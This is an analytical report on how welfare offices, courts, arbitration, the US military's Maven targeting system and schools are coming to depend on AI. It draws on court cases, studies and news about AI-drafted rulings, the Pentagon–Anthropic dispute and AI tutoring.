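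The claimants' organisations blame the jobcentres, and one said it was shocked at how harshly they now decide. In 2025, about a third of lawsuits and between a quarter and a third of objections led to at least a partial correction. In 51% of the successful objections, the deciding factor was an error or omission by the authority. Germany has also replaced Bürgergeld, its previous basic benefit, with a harsher scheme. In November 2026, taz described the new scheme's effect on one family.

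Chatbot advice and benefit cuts could each explain the jump in emergency cases. *KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte* cites lawyers in Saxony who say chatbots sometimes recommend an emergency application too soon, but someone whose jobcentre stops paying their rent does face a real emergency. Success rates could help to distinguish the two explanations. They should fall if AI mainly adds weak cases, but hold steady or rise if jobcentres are making more wrongful cuts.

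To make that comparison, a court would have to know which applications AI wrote. Nobody knows this in Saxony, where emergency applications rose by about 120% in a year. In May 2026, the federal government said it had no reliable figures showing a recent rise in AI-written filings in courts other than the social courts (Bundestag, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026). The growth also starts from a low base. New social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a welfare association.

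Some of the surge is probably good. According to the same Bundestag document, there are 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, so a chatbot may be the only legal help a claimant can find. If a quarter or more of objections are at least partly justified, people who would once have given up may now be getting money they were owed. But NRV (2026), a German judges' association, warns that claimants may wait longer because courts must examine AI-written submissions carefully too.

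### How strong the loop is

These developments could form a loop. AI makes appeals easier to write, so offices and courts receive more and longer ones, and turn to AI to get through them. Claimants then find it harder to manage without AI of their own, and send in still more appeals. Both sides could come to depend on AI this way although neither wanted to, as the fifth premise describes.

Some evidence suggests that offices respond with AI. In 21 of the 84 cases (25%), governments introduced AI tools explicitly because of the surge, and nearly all of these tools were limited to one task, such as detecting fake medical certificates. This share doesn't apply to public services in general, because Schmitz and colleagues included only services with a surge that somebody had already linked to AI. There is hardly any evidence for the last step. Chatbots are cheap and lawyers are scarce, so German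 claimants have good reasons to use a chatbot whether or not the jobcentre uses AI.

Agencies also adopt AI for reasons unrelated to any flood of claims. DWP introduced its advances model in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because of fraud. Staff cuts are another reason. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

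Rojas was discussing AI agents on computer networks, not benefit decisions, though the department also runs the main US food assistance programme. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges, would let them run without a person only where an agency had analysed its networks and managed the risks well, and called for regulation. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop. Still, a benefits office that had lost its staff could make the same argument about its caseworkers.

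Governments can interrupt the loop by making claims harder again, as they did in 14 of the 84 cases (17%). The presidents of Germany's state social courts have proposed a €15 fee for each emergency application. Justice ministers disagreed about the fee in November 2026 because it could also deter people with a good case, and they asked a working group for proposals by February. Deutschlandfunk's *Recht darf nicht vom Geldbeutel abhängen* (2026) reports that VdK opposes the fee and wants courts to get more staff and better technology. If the technology includes AI, that remedy would strengthen the loop.

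Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to work in most cases, and think governments may choose them by default because they are quick to introduce. But the obstacles would deter poor and vulnerable people most, and many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) suggests making one person's case useful to others, so that fewer people need to bring their own. For example, if a court ruled that a relative's loan is not income and every office then applied the ruling, other claimants would not need to appeal on that point.

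### Whether AI is the main channel in welfare

AI is not yet the main channel for decisions about UK benefits. The NAO's October 2025 report on fraud and error counted one machine learning model in use at DWP and four in development or testing. DWP had planned for the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025, and the government is now paying for up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff. To find doubtful claims, DWP also began asking banks in October 2026 to flag accounts that may break certain eligibility rules, as it announced in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*.

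After a cyberattack in November 2026, DWP took some pension and benefit services offline for more than 48 hours. According to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*, it kept making regular payments and assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines. So people could still reach the department by an older route, the telephone, at least for a few days. The attack did not test whether caseworkers could decide claims without software.

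The review trial could expand AI's role in coordination sooner than its role in knowledge, because a model that picks claims also determines what thousands of reviewers work on. If DWP used the model for every review at the 2024–25 rate, AI would choose more than 900,000 claims a year for checking, even though people would make every decision.

AI may already be the main source of legal advice for some groups of claimants. People who file emergency applications in Germany are the most likely example.

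## Adjudication: when AI drafts and a human signs

When the woman's housing appeal reaches the tribunal, AI condenses the file and drafts a ruling for a judge to sign. A ruling does more than a caseworker's refusal. It settles the dispute for both sides, it must give reasons that the losing side can attack on appeal, and if it comes from a high enough court, later courts have to follow it. A mistake in the draft can therefore become law that applies to people who had nothing to do with the case.

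In a survey of 112 judges by Northwestern researchers, 60% said they used at least one AI tool, and just over 22% used AI tools weekly or daily (Axios, *May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026). *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) describes courts in Brazil, China and the US bringing AI into core judicial work as well as into case management and dealings with the public. The rise in AI-written claims gives courts another reason to use AI.

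### How a mistake becomes precedent

The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel points out in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that when a lawyer misuses AI, the damage usually ends with the case, but when a judge does, the ruling can affect future cases. The opposing side also has a strong reason to check a lawyer's citations, while people tend to trust a judge's.

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) concerned false precedents that survived an appeal. In August 2024, a company law tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The tribunal cited six precedents. Three of the citations matched no case, and the other three were to real judgments that did not contain the quoted passages. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not supplied the citations and that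 the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal repeated all six and dismissed the appeal. The Supreme Court set both decisions aside in July 2026.

The appeal tribunal was supposed to be the safeguard, but it only had to take the first tribunal's authorities for granted to repeat the mistake, whether or not the two shared an AI model. Nobody knows how common such cases are. In June 2026, a Georgia appeals court reversed an order that contained at least one invented case, according to *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026). The office that administers the US federal courts told a senator in 2025 that it did not systematically track such incidents (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

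A model's tendency to read a word in a particular way is much harder to spot than an invented case, which is easy to find once someone looks for it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a US appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge disclosed this, and the point did not decide the case. But if many judges ask the same few models whether "income" ordinarily includes a loan from a relative, the models' reading could become the legal meaning. Once a higher court had adopted it, even judges who never use AI would have to apply it, and replacing the models would not change the law.

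### The AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it with a binding decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025 for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had previously used an AI tool to generate awards. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and human experts then helped refine it.

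The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence. If either declines, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. The AI summarizes what each party submitted, and the parties check that the summaries are accurate.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the documents.
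4. A human arbitrator, whom the AAA has trained to review AI-generated analyses, revises the draft where necessary and issues the final award.

The parties see the summary but not the draft, so a builder can object if the summary leaves out an invoice, but not if the draft misreads the contract. Only the arbitrator can catch that misreading before the award becomes binding, and courts usually overturn awards only on narrow grounds.

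The AAA reports that the system resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35% or more. It published these figures before the launch and attributes them to early testing, so they do not describe live cases. They also do not measure how much work the arbitrators did. If most of the saving comes from paying arbitrators for fewer hours, the AI could be doing the tedious parts well, or the arbitrators could be reading less. It would help to know how long arbitrators spend on each draft and how often they change the outcome, though infrequent changes could mean either good drafts or careless review.

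An arbitration award does not bind later arbitrators, so a mistake cannot spread through precedent as it would in a court. But it might spread through training. The system learned from past awards, so any habit common in those awards may appear in new drafts. If the AAA later retrained the system on awards that AI had drafted, the habit could become stronger.

For a small dispute about an unpaid invoice, this seems reasonable. Both sides have chosen it, nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and a named person is responsible for the result. The AAA plans to extend the system to other kinds of cases as the technology matures. A public tribunal that copied the procedure might not be able to let both sides choose whether to use it.

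### What makes a decision the judge's own

A signature makes a judge responsible for a ruling, but it is poor evidence that the judge decided the case. Many judges already sign drafts written by their clerks. It is hard to say how much of the work a judge can hand over.

Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, has described using AI to summarize documents for a ruling on whether the tax authority had to disclose material. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he checked the summaries and did no legal research with AI. He wrote that he had weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely himself. He also chose an easy case for using AI. Burges Salmon's *AI use in the courts* explains that the dispute was entirely on paper and that he did not have to assess anybody's honesty.

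The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) came closer to the limit. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, ordered that they stay and later enforced the order while the father tried to appeal. The judgment on enforcement contained 11 errors that both sides' lawyers accepted, including a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, cited in five paragraphs.

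On appeal, all three judges upheld the order. Two thought it was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, wrote separately. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because the acting judge had not been heard. Opperman then applied the real law to the facts, reached the same result, and referred the acting judge to the body that regulates lawyers.

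Opperman distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". An assistant may summarize, research, edit and help with drafting, but the judge has to verify whatever it produces. If the evidence had shown that a machine was the true decision-maker, Opperman would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. This was a hypothetical in one judge's opinion, so it does not bind other courts.

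A US court considered a more extreme allegation but did not have to decide where that line falls. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada judge, claiming that she had relied "wholly" on AI to decide his family court case. On August 12, 2026, a federal court dismissed the suit because judges are immune from suits over their judicial acts. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned a case before the judge. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that the judge used AI at all.

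The immunity test depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not how she reached her conclusion. That suits its purpose of stopping losing parties from suing judges personally. But even a judge who did hand over a whole decision to AI would be safe from such a suit, and the losing party would have to appeal or file a misconduct complaint. The court did not approve of AI rulings or decide whether one would be valid.

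India's Supreme Court took the strictest position, holding that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision", even if the precedents had no direct bearing on the result. This gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it can be hard on the parties, who have to argue the case again even if the first result was right. The South African judges instead left a correct order in place, which spared the children a change of school.

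All these rules work best when AI leaves visible mistakes. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* argues that a ruling is machine-made if the judge relies so heavily on AI output that the real consideration happened elsewhere. But the firm doubts that a litigant could prove it. In the South African case, the errors were discovered only because the father's lawyers checked the citations and took the results to a librarian. If the acting judge had signed an AI draft in which every citation was correct, the lawyers would have found nothing. As models invent fewer cases, courts will lose their best clue that a judge has approved a draft without properly reviewing it.

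A polished draft also makes a careless review more likely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body. GPT-4.1, now an old model, reached up to 88.4% accuracy when it could retrieve legal texts, but its written ruling scored 37 out of 100. The examiners said the ruling looked authentic at first glance, but they found its legal analysis deeply flawed. They were reading it to mark it, and a judge with a heavy caseload who was used to trusting the software might not have noticed the flaws.

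A demanding but workable standard is that the judge could explain, without the draft, why the losing side lost and what would have changed the result. To help enforce this, a court could have judges write down a provisional outcome before they open the AI's draft. It could then track how often the two outcomes differed and how often judges switched to the draft's. This would take some of the time that AI saves, so courts might do it only for a random sample of cases.

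### Experiments with AI judges

The best-known comparison between models and judges is *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025). Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or did not. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

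With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges would have seen each version, so the human result is fairly uncertain. But the models again followed the rules in a second experiment, which Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. The task was to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models were consistent and made no mistakes.

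Katz and Zamir (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They gave short cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against what seemed fair. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and models told to do justice ignored the law. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

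Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the first study but made little difference to the models in the second. This may be because a model that already follows the rule has little room to follow it more closely when given a precedent.

It is unclear whether this rigidity is a fault. In a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran argue human judges are better because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also infer GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. That inference holds only if the professionals were right to respond to sympathy. A defendant with an unappealing manner and a good legal argument might well prefer the students. The woman with the housing claim might too, if the rule favors her. But if the rule is harsh and the law lets a tribunal make exceptions, she needs a judge who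 will consider making one.

Other results make it harder to describe AI as an impartial judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less swayed than people by a person's prestige but more inclined to see victims as especially virtuous. The results varied between models and between runs. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with particular political views and backgrounds. Across 432,000 decisions, the simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants from opposite backgrounds. Because Wu assigned these roles, the study is weak evidence of how the models would judge by default, but it does show that they can respond strongly to who the defendant is.

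Judges are often criticized for disagreeing too much about sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. Compared with the judges' sentences, the models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average. The study concludes that models can be more accurate than judges because their sentences would be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

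The finding about consistency is sound, but the conclusion about accuracy does not follow. Suppose three judges would give 4, 8 and 12 years, an average of 8, and a model gives 10. The model is 2 years from that average, while the judges are on average 2.7 years from it. But if the correct sentence is 6 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by 3.3 on average, and the model gives everyone the same excessive sentence.

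### The price of consistency

The case for letting AI decide more is strongest for people who can't wait long for a ruling or pay for a lawyer. TSMP's *Judge, AI* points out that an AI judge could process many cases at once, so a shortage of human judges would not delay them. A cheap ruling within a week could be worth more to the woman than an excellent one after she has lost her home. In June 2026, the English High Court judge Joanna Smith said that AI could decide straightforward cases such as parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*).

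AI could also make the law more predictable. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country where human legislators write the laws and a state model called "Judge.AI" applies them. Citizens can ask it for an opinion before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should apply a law's words as written, have to welcome this. Under such a system, the woman could ask whether a loan counts as income before she accepted one, and get the answer the tribunal would later give.

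Today's models may not be that consistent. *LLMs in Court* compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard legal tasks and found that they interpreted the law differently, and that small changes to a prompt could alter the legal conclusion. A court system could reduce the variation by giving every judge the same model and prompt, but this would spread any mistake in the model or prompt to every court.

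Suppose 10,000 appeals a year depend on whether a relative's loan is income, and the correct answer is no. If one judge in ten gets this wrong, 1,000 claimants lose when they should have won. If every judge signs drafts from one model, and there is a one in ten chance that the model gets it wrong, the expected number is still 1,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody loses wrongly and a 10% chance that all 10,000 do. When only some judges are wrong, the losers can point to 9,000 rulings that went the other way, and a higher court can see that judges disagree. If the shared model is wrong, all the rulings agree, so no conflict between them draws attention to the mistake.

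Precedent can also work in the claimants' favour. If one of the 10,000 reaches a higher court that reads the regulations for itself, a single ruling can correct the rule for everybody. Models that follow precedent as closely as GPT-4o did could then apply the correction faster than busy judges would, provided somebody updates them. Careful human review is therefore most valuable in the courts whose rulings bind others, because an appeal judge who signs a bad draft changes the law for every tribunal below, not just the outcome of one case.

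Consent is another possible safeguard. A speech published by the Law Society of NSW argues that machines should not make judicial decisions on their own unless the parties give fully informed consent. The AAA's customers choose its AI arbitrator, and both sides can still choose ordinary arbitration. But a claimant is less free to refuse an AI ruling on Friday if a human one would take eight months, especially if she is behind with the rent. Her consent also covers only her own case, so a ruling that became a precedent would bind people who had not consented.

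## Security: speed, secrecy and reliance on a few companies

Armies and intelligence agencies may come to depend on AI faster than courts or welfare offices do, because an army that adopts it more slowly than its enemy can lose a war, while a slow court gets a backlog. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the US general Chris Donahue told the journalist Katrina Manson that adversaries would leave the US no choice about using such systems.

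Secrecy also weakens outside checks. The lawyers in the South African custody case could ask a librarian about a suspicious citation, but people working from a classified target list can't consult outsiders so freely. The military has few suppliers to choose from because few companies' models run on its classified networks.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System is a map-based program that combines intelligence from sources such as drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and helps staff choose and strike targets. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, started by the Pentagon in 2017 to analyse drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

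To plan a strike, staff watch live video in which image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target. A user checks the label and selects the target. The software then ranks the weapons available nearby by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

When the US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Such models let staff ask questions in ordinary language, find patterns in thousands of detections and get suggestions for what to do next. They also helped write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*.

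Maven comes closer to being a main channel than anything yet in welfare or the courts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command now uses Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as a celebrated Iraq war team of more than 2,000. If the software failed, a team of 20 could not do the same work by hand.

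People still give the final order to strike, but they do less of the work that leads up to it. Manson found that Maven's designers had counted six points in the decision process that involved a person. In 2023 and 2024, before language models had spread through the system, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. One officer described accepting the algorithm's outputs in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The caseworker with forty files does the same, but the early Maven models were wrong more than half the time, and a mistake could kill someone.

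### How many targets in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams worked at once and planners could have chosen many of the targets beforehand. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports the administration's count of 11,000 targets by the end of March, which is about 340 a day. Central Command says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Manson cautions that the number of strikes isn't necessarily due to AI.

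Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* gives a much larger figure. It states that "targeting output" rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the war, and attributes this to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who spoke to Wired. The figure is probably an estimate of how many targets the system could process, and it comes from an agency that helped to run Maven. If it were a count of strikes, the US would have passed 11,000 on the third day. Manson's book offers a likely explanation for the number. CSIS reports that an unnamed official of the same agency told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster, which would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000.

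Outsiders can't check how carefully staff reviewed each target. On the first morning, US forces hit a school in the town of Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls, according to *Kill Chain*, an essay by artificialbureaucracy. Within days people were asking whether Claude had picked the school, and Congress asked the Defense Secretary how much the military had used AI in the strikes. But Project Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests for years, and its budget is classified.

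The same system could help an investigator who has access to it. Maven tags every piece of data, so the military could reconstruct who saw what and when better than with printouts from separate terminals. Manson argues that the public would need to know how long staff spend on each decision and how many sources they use to confirm a target. The military could publish averages for both without revealing any particular target.

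### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded new terms allowing any lawful use. It argued that both restrictions left many cases unclear and that it could not negotiate them one by one with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

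The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply its tools on the government's terms. It also threatened to blacklist the company as a danger to the supply chain, which is hard to reconcile with the first threat. An NPR story preserved in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Expands Context on Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* reports both threats and puts the contract's value at up to $200 million.

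Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, but wrote in the same post that Anthropic would continue to serve the department (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The war with Iran began a day later, with Claude in use. On March 5, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation (Fortune, 2026).

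Contractors reacted faster than the Pentagon. Within days, defence technology firms were replacing Claude, and Reuters expected Lockheed Martin to do the same, according to Capital Brief. On March 17, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

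Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for criticizing official policy and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation* gives both dates. The rulings do not conflict, since the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling but that the law it was applying did not require a bad motive.

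The majority's reasoning bears on the fourth premise, that dependence gives power to whoever controls the AI. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they held the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

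On that reasoning, almost any provider has this power, since every provider trains its model and decides what the model will refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in dissent that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). A buyer that knows the restrictions in advance can at least plan around them, which it can't do with a hidden fault.

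In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing.

### What it took to leave

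The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline. On September 10, Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, said that 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But former officials and contractors told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On October 5, just over seven months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

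Seven months is quick for replacing part of a weapons system during a war, though slow for a department that called the product a security risk. The replacement was possible because OpenAI, Google and xAI had models ready and were willing to supply them. Anthropic could refuse the new terms, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from turning to other suppliers. Michael said some Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

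However, the Pentagon had replaced one language model with others rather than with people. Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. Having several suppliers will improve the Pentagon's bargaining position, but it may not provide independent checks, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Managers are also making AI harder to avoid. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

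Palantir may have gained the most durable position. The new models also need access to the military's data, and in Maven they get it through Palantir's software. The company says the software works with many models, which makes it easier to replace a model but not to replace Palantir. In March 2026, during the dispute, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent program in its budget. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

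This doesn't mean AI already does most of the military's thinking. Another official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official couldn't build agents or connect AI to an inbox.

### Private knowledge about public codes

Companies can also know more than the state about a danger to the public. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help to keep the internet secure, while its researchers were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they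 found the weaknesses.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government codes and breaks foreign ones, had warned that the discoveries were a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both assessments can be true if an attack would take time to develop. The NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for it. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP reads the companies' joint statement as a sign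 that they have not suspended it.

Withholding the details is easy to defend, because publishing them would help attackers before banks and hospitals could switch to the new standards. But it leaves a bank having to trust two companies and an intelligence agency about how urgent the problem is. The fix requires less trust, because the new standards are public and outside cryptographers can test them.

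States have long kept secrets about codes, and the NSA may already have known about these weaknesses. It is newer for private companies to make such a discovery with their own AI and then tell the government. The secret may not last, since two companies found weaknesses separately and others could too. Someone could also steal it. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies' security could withstand ordinary attacks but not spying by foreign states.

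### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Policing is usually more open than war, because the police have to bring their evidence to court. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photos. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody before the case against him collapsed.

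The contractor's choice depended on the software's match, although it looked like a second piece of evidence. Software that searches a huge collection of photos for the closest match will often find an innocent person who looks like the suspect. Someone who then compares that person's photo with the same blurry video is likely to accept the match.

Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police would need independent evidence before arresting someone based on a facial recognition match, or on a photo line-up that directly followed one. The case shows that an outsider can force a police department to restore a check, though it took more than four years and Williams had to know that software had picked him. The software was much simpler than today's AI, and the case doesn't show that Detroit's police couldn't work without it.

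### Whether the state is the stronger party

States have ways to resist dependence that a welfare claimant or a small firm lacks. They can replace a supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026. It had done so before, when Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018 and Palantir took its place. States can also make a supplier depend on them. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life" when the company's Pentagon business was fading. The latest US defence budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, and few companies will want to miss the chance to win some of it.

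Compelling a company is less certain to work. The US government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but blacklisted it instead, and one court found part of that punishment unconstitutional. A government could order a company to hand over its current model, but it would be harder to make the company's researchers build a good successor. A government also can't demand a discovery it doesn't know about, such as a new weakness in its codes.

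The US and its AI suppliers depend on each other, so the US is a poor example of a state under a company's control. That balance could shift if one provider got far ahead of the rest, because replacing it would then mean fighting with a worse model. The balance already looks different for US allies. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, and some allies share intelligence with Washington through the system. A small ally could stop buying, but its defence budget is too small to give it much leverage over Palantir or OpenAI.

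Even if a state and its suppliers had equal power, that would not necessarily protect anyone else. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued partly about the surveillance of Americans, who had no part in the negotiations. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to companies more willing to accept them.

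## Education: whether people keep the ability to do without AI

The caseworker with forty files could still check the regulations because she learned them before she had the software. Students who learn with AI from the start may never learn enough to check its work, or to do that work themselves if the AI failed or became too expensive. A welfare office that depends on AI can recover by hiring people who know the rules. If schools stop producing such people, the next generation could depend on AI too.

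Marks are a poor guide to whether this is happening. Suppose the woman's son uses his school's AI tutor to learn percentages, and his homework improves. He may still be unable to work out a percentage on paper a month later or notice when the tutor gets one wrong, and he may never want to ask his teacher or open the textbook instead. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher at the University of Tartu in Estonia, writes in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that a student may submit a flawless essay without being able to reconstruct its reasoning or justify its claims.

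### Taking the AI away

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and co-authors describe a trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 that compared the quality of students' work with their lasting learning. Nearly a thousand students reviewed maths topics with their teachers, practised, and then took a closed-book exam. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with only its textbook and notes, with a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and gave hints instead of answers.

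Compared with the textbook group, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. The tutor's design prevented the loss, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain on the exam. The students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to use it differently.

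GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly about half the time, while current models rarely get school maths wrong. If someone repeated the trial today, practice scores would probably rise further. The effect on exam scores is harder to predict, because students would pick up fewer wrong methods from the chatbot but could still copy its answers without solving the problems themselves.

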